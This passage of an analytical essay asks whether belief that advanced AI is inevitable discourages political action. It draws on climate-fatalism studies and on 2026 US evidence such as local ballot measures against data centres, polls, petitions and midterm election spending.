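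The researchers' closest measure was whether people would share a post about climate change on social media. All or nearly all of the interventions increased willingness to share, and the gloomy text had the largest effect, at 12.1%. It increased willingness even among many people who doubted climate change. If the text had made people fatalistic, they should have seen little point in posting. But sharing a post takes seconds, and this one offered a remedy by telling readers that giving up meat and dairy at two meals out of three could cut food-related emissions by 60%. The result excludes the third of participants who said they didn't use social media.

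In *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, Feldman and Hart (2015) tested whether messages about political efficacy affected two kinds of political participation by changing people's hope, fear and anger. In an online experiment with a national sample, some people read only about the harmful effects of climate change. Others read a message stressing that people like them can take part in politics, that officials respond, or that political action would help address the problem.

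Such a test is much closer to the fatalism hypothesis than one about thermostats, because it varies people's beliefs about politics. It also has a weakness common to studies of emotions. The experiment randomly assigned messages but not levels of hope, so people who are hopeful by temperament might also be more active for other reasons. In a review of climate communication, Rode and Ditto (2021) cite Feldman and Hart's work as evidence that hope is positively related to activism, which is a weaker claim than saying that hope causes activism.

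Rode and Ditto also cite a meta-analysis which found that frightening messages reliably change attitudes on many subjects, especially when they tell people what they can do about the danger. Salomon and colleagues looked for the same combination in climate change, but only one of their 14 tests showed that fear changed the effect of believing in one's own influence. Their participants may already have been too frightened for more fear to matter, since the most common answer to "How scary is climate change?" was 7 out of 7.

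The finding with the best experimental support is that people intend to do less at home when they think individual action is useless. Some evidence suggests that this belief has little effect on support for climate policies. It is still uncertain whether it reduces political action on climate change.

### How far the climate findings apply to AI

Climate change is already under way, whereas nobody has yet built superhuman AI. Someone who says it's too late to prevent climate change is partly right, because carbon dioxide emitted decades ago is still warming the planet. But she can still limit the damage, since each tonne of emissions avoided slightly reduces the warming. Nothing physical commits companies to building advanced AI, as OpenAI's pauses showed, so people who think AI is unstoppable must be relying mostly on predictions about how companies and governments will behave.

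In the climate survey, believing that most people won't bother to cut emissions counted as constructive doubt, and people who held such doubts were slightly more willing to act. This is probably the most useful result for AI. Someone who thinks advanced AI is coming because companies are greedy and Congress is idle has a similar kind of doubt. Someone who thinks technology follows its own logic, whoever is in charge, is more like the person who says that nobody can fight Mother Nature. If the pattern carries over, belief in inevitability should discourage people who think technology can't be controlled much more than people who blame companies and Congress. Pollsters could check this by asking people why they think nobody will stop AI and what they have done about it. Constructive doubt alone probably wouldn't lead to much action, because its link with political action on climate was only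 0.09.

The findings about household energy use are less likely to apply to AI. People burn fuel every day and can burn less, so it makes sense to ask whether they feel responsible. Cancelling a chatbot subscription is only a weak equivalent, because few people feel that they are personally training the next model, and those who have never used a chatbot have nothing to cancel. Salomon and colleagues' moral explanation depends on people seeing their own conduct as harmful, and with AI most would sooner blame a handful of companies.

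The result on policy support seems more relevant. If people can believe that adjusting their own thermostat makes no difference and still support climate laws, they can presumably believe that boycotting chatbots is useless and still support AI regulation. Consistent with this, large majorities support regulating AI, and many people feel they have little control over it.

Losing faith that politicians will listen could nevertheless do more damage to campaigns on AI than to campaigns on climate. Climate campaigners who give up on Congress can still insulate their homes, persuade their employers to buy electric vans or put solar panels on a church roof. AI campaigners have fewer alternatives, and those they have, such as lobbying a state legislature or opposing a local data centre, are also political.

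People also disagree about whether advanced AI is bad. Hardly anyone looks forward to a hotter planet, so climate fatalism is nearly always gloomy. But many people hope AI will bring new medicines or cheaper goods, and companies often present its arrival as certain and welcome. Someone who thinks AI is inevitable may therefore do nothing because they are content. People may also find it easier to rationalize AI's arrival, because it has more benefits to dwell on. Researchers comparing the two subjects should look mainly at people worried about AI, just as the 2013 climate survey left out people who were sure global warming wasn't happening.

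The contrast between easy and demanding actions should apply fairly well to AI, because it has little to do with the climate. Alarming texts made people more willing to share a post, but not to spend time on a dull task. The petition experiment on AI and automation found a similar gap between promising to sign and signing. Campaigners who describe AI as a catastrophe will probably get many reposts but few new volunteers. They may get fewer reposts than climate campaigners did, unless they also suggest an action as simple as eating less meat.

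Stories of successful campaigns could reduce fatalism about AI more than fatalism about climate change. Relatively few companies made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and governments agreed on a treaty to phase them out. AI development also involves only a few companies, whereas carbon dioxide comes from nearly every factory, farm and car. Reading about the ozone treaty might therefore do more to persuade people that governments could restrain AI companies than that they could cut carbon emissions, although rivalry between the United States and China could make the comparison with AI less convincing.

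All these predictions are somewhat doubtful, because experts have done badly at easier ones. In an experiment linked to the 63-country study, researchers asked behavioural scientists and members of the public to predict how the climate interventions would affect Americans. The scientists did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as "no intervention will have any effect". Using climate studies to predict how people will respond to messages about AI is harder, because both the subject and the message are different.

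## What citizens have done about AI

In 2026 many Americans took political action against data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. This suggests that believing AI is inevitable does not make most people give up on politics. Far fewer Americans have campaigned about the models themselves.

### Opposition to data centres

In February and March 2026, 49% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they opposed new data centres in their area, while 21% supported them. By June and July, opposition had risen to 61% and support had fallen to 14%. Most respondents took both surveys, and the answers of this group shifted by about as much, so many people changed their minds. All of the growth was in strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%.

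Over the same months, the share of people who expected AI to harm the United States and the share who wanted more regulation barely changed. People therefore turned against data centres without becoming noticeably more worried about AI. Opposition to data centres was almost as high among heavy users of AI (60%) as among people who never used it (64%).

In an August survey of 1,000 adults, researchers asked people to explain their opposition to data centers in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Much of the opposition may have little to do with AI, since only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

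But people don't always mention everything that bothers them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said in a webinar covered by Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, that objections about water and electricity were reasonable, but that wider anxieties about AI also influenced how people saw data centres.

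Local opposition has stopped some data centre projects. In May 2026 Axios reported that developers had cancelled a record number in the first quarter amid resistance from communities, citing Heatmap Pro, which tracks such projects. Axios doesn't give the number, and cancellations could have risen because developers proposed more projects, without opponents becoming any more successful. Analysts at Morgan Stanley nevertheless thought public pushback was becoming "a binding constraint" on the industry.

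Opponents have had less success against projects that already have permits. Ohio has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, and those with permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects approvals a developer already holds. It adds that new limits may let owners of existing data centres charge higher rents, because they will face less competition.

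### Forty-one local votes

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres. They favoured limiting development in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The table groups the measures by their proposed effect.

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Approved |
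| Ban some data centres, usually large ones | 12 | Approved |
| Halt development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Require a public vote on certain projects | 2 | Approved |
| Introduce zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Express opposition, with no legal force | 2 | Approved |
| Express support, with no legal force | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezone land so that developers could build | 4 | Rejected |
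| Allow data centres on a particular site | 1 | Rejected |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Require a review of certain developments | 1 | Rejected |

The last row, from Harwood, North Dakota, is the exception. The results were lopsided but less drastic than some headlines suggested. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) claimed in its headline that all ten states had voted to ban data centres, but only five towns and cities banned them completely, and nine of the 41 measures had no legal force.

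Ohio held 21 of the votes. Its eleven full or partial bans passed with 61% to 82% of the vote, averaging 73%, in WVXU's unofficial results. Nationally, 76% of voters told an NBC News exit poll that they would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The two figures are close, so most people in these places who disliked data centres seem to have voted for the bans. The comparison is rough, because towns that put a ban on the ballot probably had stronger opposition than most.

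This does not look like withdrawal, but the voters were already at the polls, and marking one more box takes seconds. Signing a petition takes more effort, and only about 3% of respondents did so in the Change.org experiment. A much smaller group did the harder work in Ohio. Barry Blankenship started a resistance group in Trenton after developers proposed two projects near his home, and a coalition of lawyers and residents helped more than a dozen communities draft their measures. The organization Conserve Ohio is now collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment banning large data centres.

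Some voters also punished the officials responsible. In Piqua, at least 70% voted to remove each of three city commissioners, and in Urbana 73% voted to remove the mayor.

### Nearby decisions and a distant technology

Residents can oppose a proposed data centre because it has a known site and developer and needs a council's approval. They can go to the council meeting and, if they lose, sometimes overturn the decision. Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned more than 500 acres beside a proposed data centre campus in February 2026, and voters reversed all the changes in November. Residents have no comparable way to oppose the training of a new AI model, because a company can start without local approval and most people wouldn't know when it had started.

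People may therefore feel able to stop a building from going up but powerless over the technology inside it. Blankenship concluded from the Ohio results that "when the power of the people comes together, we can beat money". That is collective efficacy, whereas the truck driver in the AP-NORC poll thought he could do nothing to control AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the webinar that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control" but weren't angry about any one thing that AI had done. If Mamo is right, feeling a loss of control didn't stop people from voting and may have given some of them a reason to vote.

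The psychological experiments on bans suggest something similar, since people resisted a restriction more when they saw a way out of it. But a simpler explanation for why people act locally is that a data centre next door affects their own water, electricity and sleep. Nearness seems to matter less for opinions than for actions. In October's ABC poll, opposition to new data centres anywhere in the country was only 6 points lower than opposition to one nearby.

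Someone can also fight a data centre while believing that nobody can stop AI. If she wins, the developer may build in the next county, and she may be content with that. The votes in Ohio are good evidence that people haven't given up on local politics, but only weak evidence of whether those people think anyone can prevent advanced AI.

### Petitions and protests

Campaigns about the technology itself have been smaller. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, which is a lot for a petition about a technology nobody has built. But in the institute's own survey, about 64% of American adults wanted superhuman AI never developed, or not until someone proves it safe. Even a million American signers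 would be less than 1% of those adults. Most of them had probably never heard of the statement, so the small share who signed is poor evidence of fatalism.

Protests show the same contrast between AI itself and the data centres built for it. In June 2025 a few dozen people gathered outside the London offices of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, to accuse it of breaking its safety promises. In the United States, protesters have often gone to town halls instead. A photograph in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) shows people protesting against an AI data centre outside the municipal building in Kenilworth, New Jersey, on 21 October 2026. Crowd counts are patchy, and members of Congress don't generally publish how many calls and letters they receive about AI, so election returns are a much more reliable record of what people have done.

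Opposition to data centres has also changed local politics outside the United States. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, a party that opposed a huge data centre for Meta became the largest on the council in March 2022, and Meta dropped the plan that summer. ChatGPT had not yet come out, and residents objected mainly to the loss of farmland and the use of green electricity, so a campaign against a data centre can evidently succeed without being about advanced AI.

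### How much AI mattered in the midterms

In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes. Only 1% chose it, Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, told a webinar, according to Mills. Before the election, 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

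The exit polls seem to show the opposite. In NBC's poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

These results are compatible because the questions differ. A voter who can choose only one issue and worries most about prices will choose prices, however much she also dislikes data centres. If a pollster asks her about data centres by name, she can call them crucial and say the same about several other issues. If NBC's two polls describe roughly the same voters, at least 20% considered data centres crucial but put another issue first. Reason's claim that a majority called data centres "a top issue" is overstated, since most of that majority only called them a major factor. But the 1% figure also understates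 how much people cared. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

It is hard to tell whether the issue changed any results. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Democrats did well almost everywhere. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that calling it an AI election was "wish-casting". He thought voters were judging Trump and the economy.

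Newsweek's main evidence that Republicans lost seats because of AI is weak. It had rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. Interpreting this requires knowing what share of all House Republicans were boosters. If 80% were, about 12 of the 15 losers would be expected to be boosters even if AI had no effect, so 13 would be unremarkable.

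The August survey is somewhat better evidence. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were more likely to favour Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Data centres may have won votes for Democrats, or people who already planned to vote for a Democrat may have adopted that candidate's view of data centres. Most Republicans who opposed a local data centre still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News.

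However, Reason mentions a finding that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats gained little by attacking them. For example, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state the future "epicenter of AI development" but later announced a halt to new permits, and he still lost. Democrats may also have used these advertisements mainly in places where they expected a hard race.

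### Money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. Public First, which Amodei helped fund, supports stricter rules. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants lighter federal regulation. The table gives figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

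| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI, so its higher success rate doesn't mean that voters preferred its position. The networks clashed most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost. But in November, two candidates who had written major AI laws in Colorado and California won House seats with Public First's help, and Leading the Future's side lost a Senate race in South Carolina that Republicans had expected to win easily.

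The two networks are weak evidence about ordinary citizens, because much of each network's money came from people who had made fortunes in technology. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both largely stayed out of the general election. According to Newsweek, Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, more than the two networks spent in total.

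### Why opinion hasn't led to more action

Most Americans want AI developed more slowly, but few have done anything about it beyond voting on data centres. Fatalism is one possible reason. The election doesn't rule it out. Nobody was asked to vote on how fast companies may develop AI, so the results can't show how many people would have thought such a vote pointless and ignored it.

Low salience could explain the gap without fatalism. People have limited time for politics, and someone who puts prices and corruption ahead of AI will probably spend it on those. But fatalism may be part of the reason people rank AI low. Someone who is sure nobody can stop AI has good reason to rank it low among issues for politicians to solve. Cygnal's 1% therefore doesn't rule out fatalism as an explanation.

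The parties may also have given voters no clear choice on slowing AI. On Newsweek's scale, which runs from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), the two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A voter who wanted frontier AI slowed would have found it hard to tell which party to support. About four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI.

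Voters do see some difference, though. Democrats were 65 points more likely than Republicans to think Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That gap was the smallest of any issue the Annenberg Public Policy Center tested, but it is still very large. Many people may have named the politician they liked without knowing what either would do about AI.

The local ballot measures fit this explanation fairly well. Voters faced a plain question that had nothing to do with a candidate, and those of both parties answered it in much the same way, according to Persily. But data centres are nearer to people than frontier AI is, people care more about them, and officials can still block them, so comparing the two can't show which of these differences matters.

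None of the polls, petitions or election returns recorded whether participants thought AI was inevitable. Researchers could interview several thousand people before an election, asking whether anyone could prevent advanced AI, how much the issue matters to them compared with others, and whether the candidates differ on it. After the election, they would find out what each person did, checking public voting records where possible. The explanations predict different results, so such a study could help test them.

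| Explanation | Who should do least about AI | What should make them do more |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | People who think nobody can prevent it, even if they care a great deal and see a difference between the candidates | Seeing a government successfully restrain an AI company |
| Low salience | People who care more about other issues, whatever they think governments can do | An event that makes AI matter to them, such as losing a job to it |
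| No clear choice | People who see no difference between the candidates | A referendum, or a candidate with a distinctive position |

All three could be true of different people. Interviewing the same people repeatedly could show whether they stopped caring about AI before or after deciding that nobody could stop it.

If Conserve Ohio's amendment reaches the ballot, it could provide another test, because people in parts of the state with no planned data centres will face the same clear question as people living beside a proposed site. If far more of them leave it blank, a clear choice is not enough, and people also need a reason to care or to think their vote will matter. If they vote against data centres by margins like Piqua's, having a clear choice matters more than living near a data centre.
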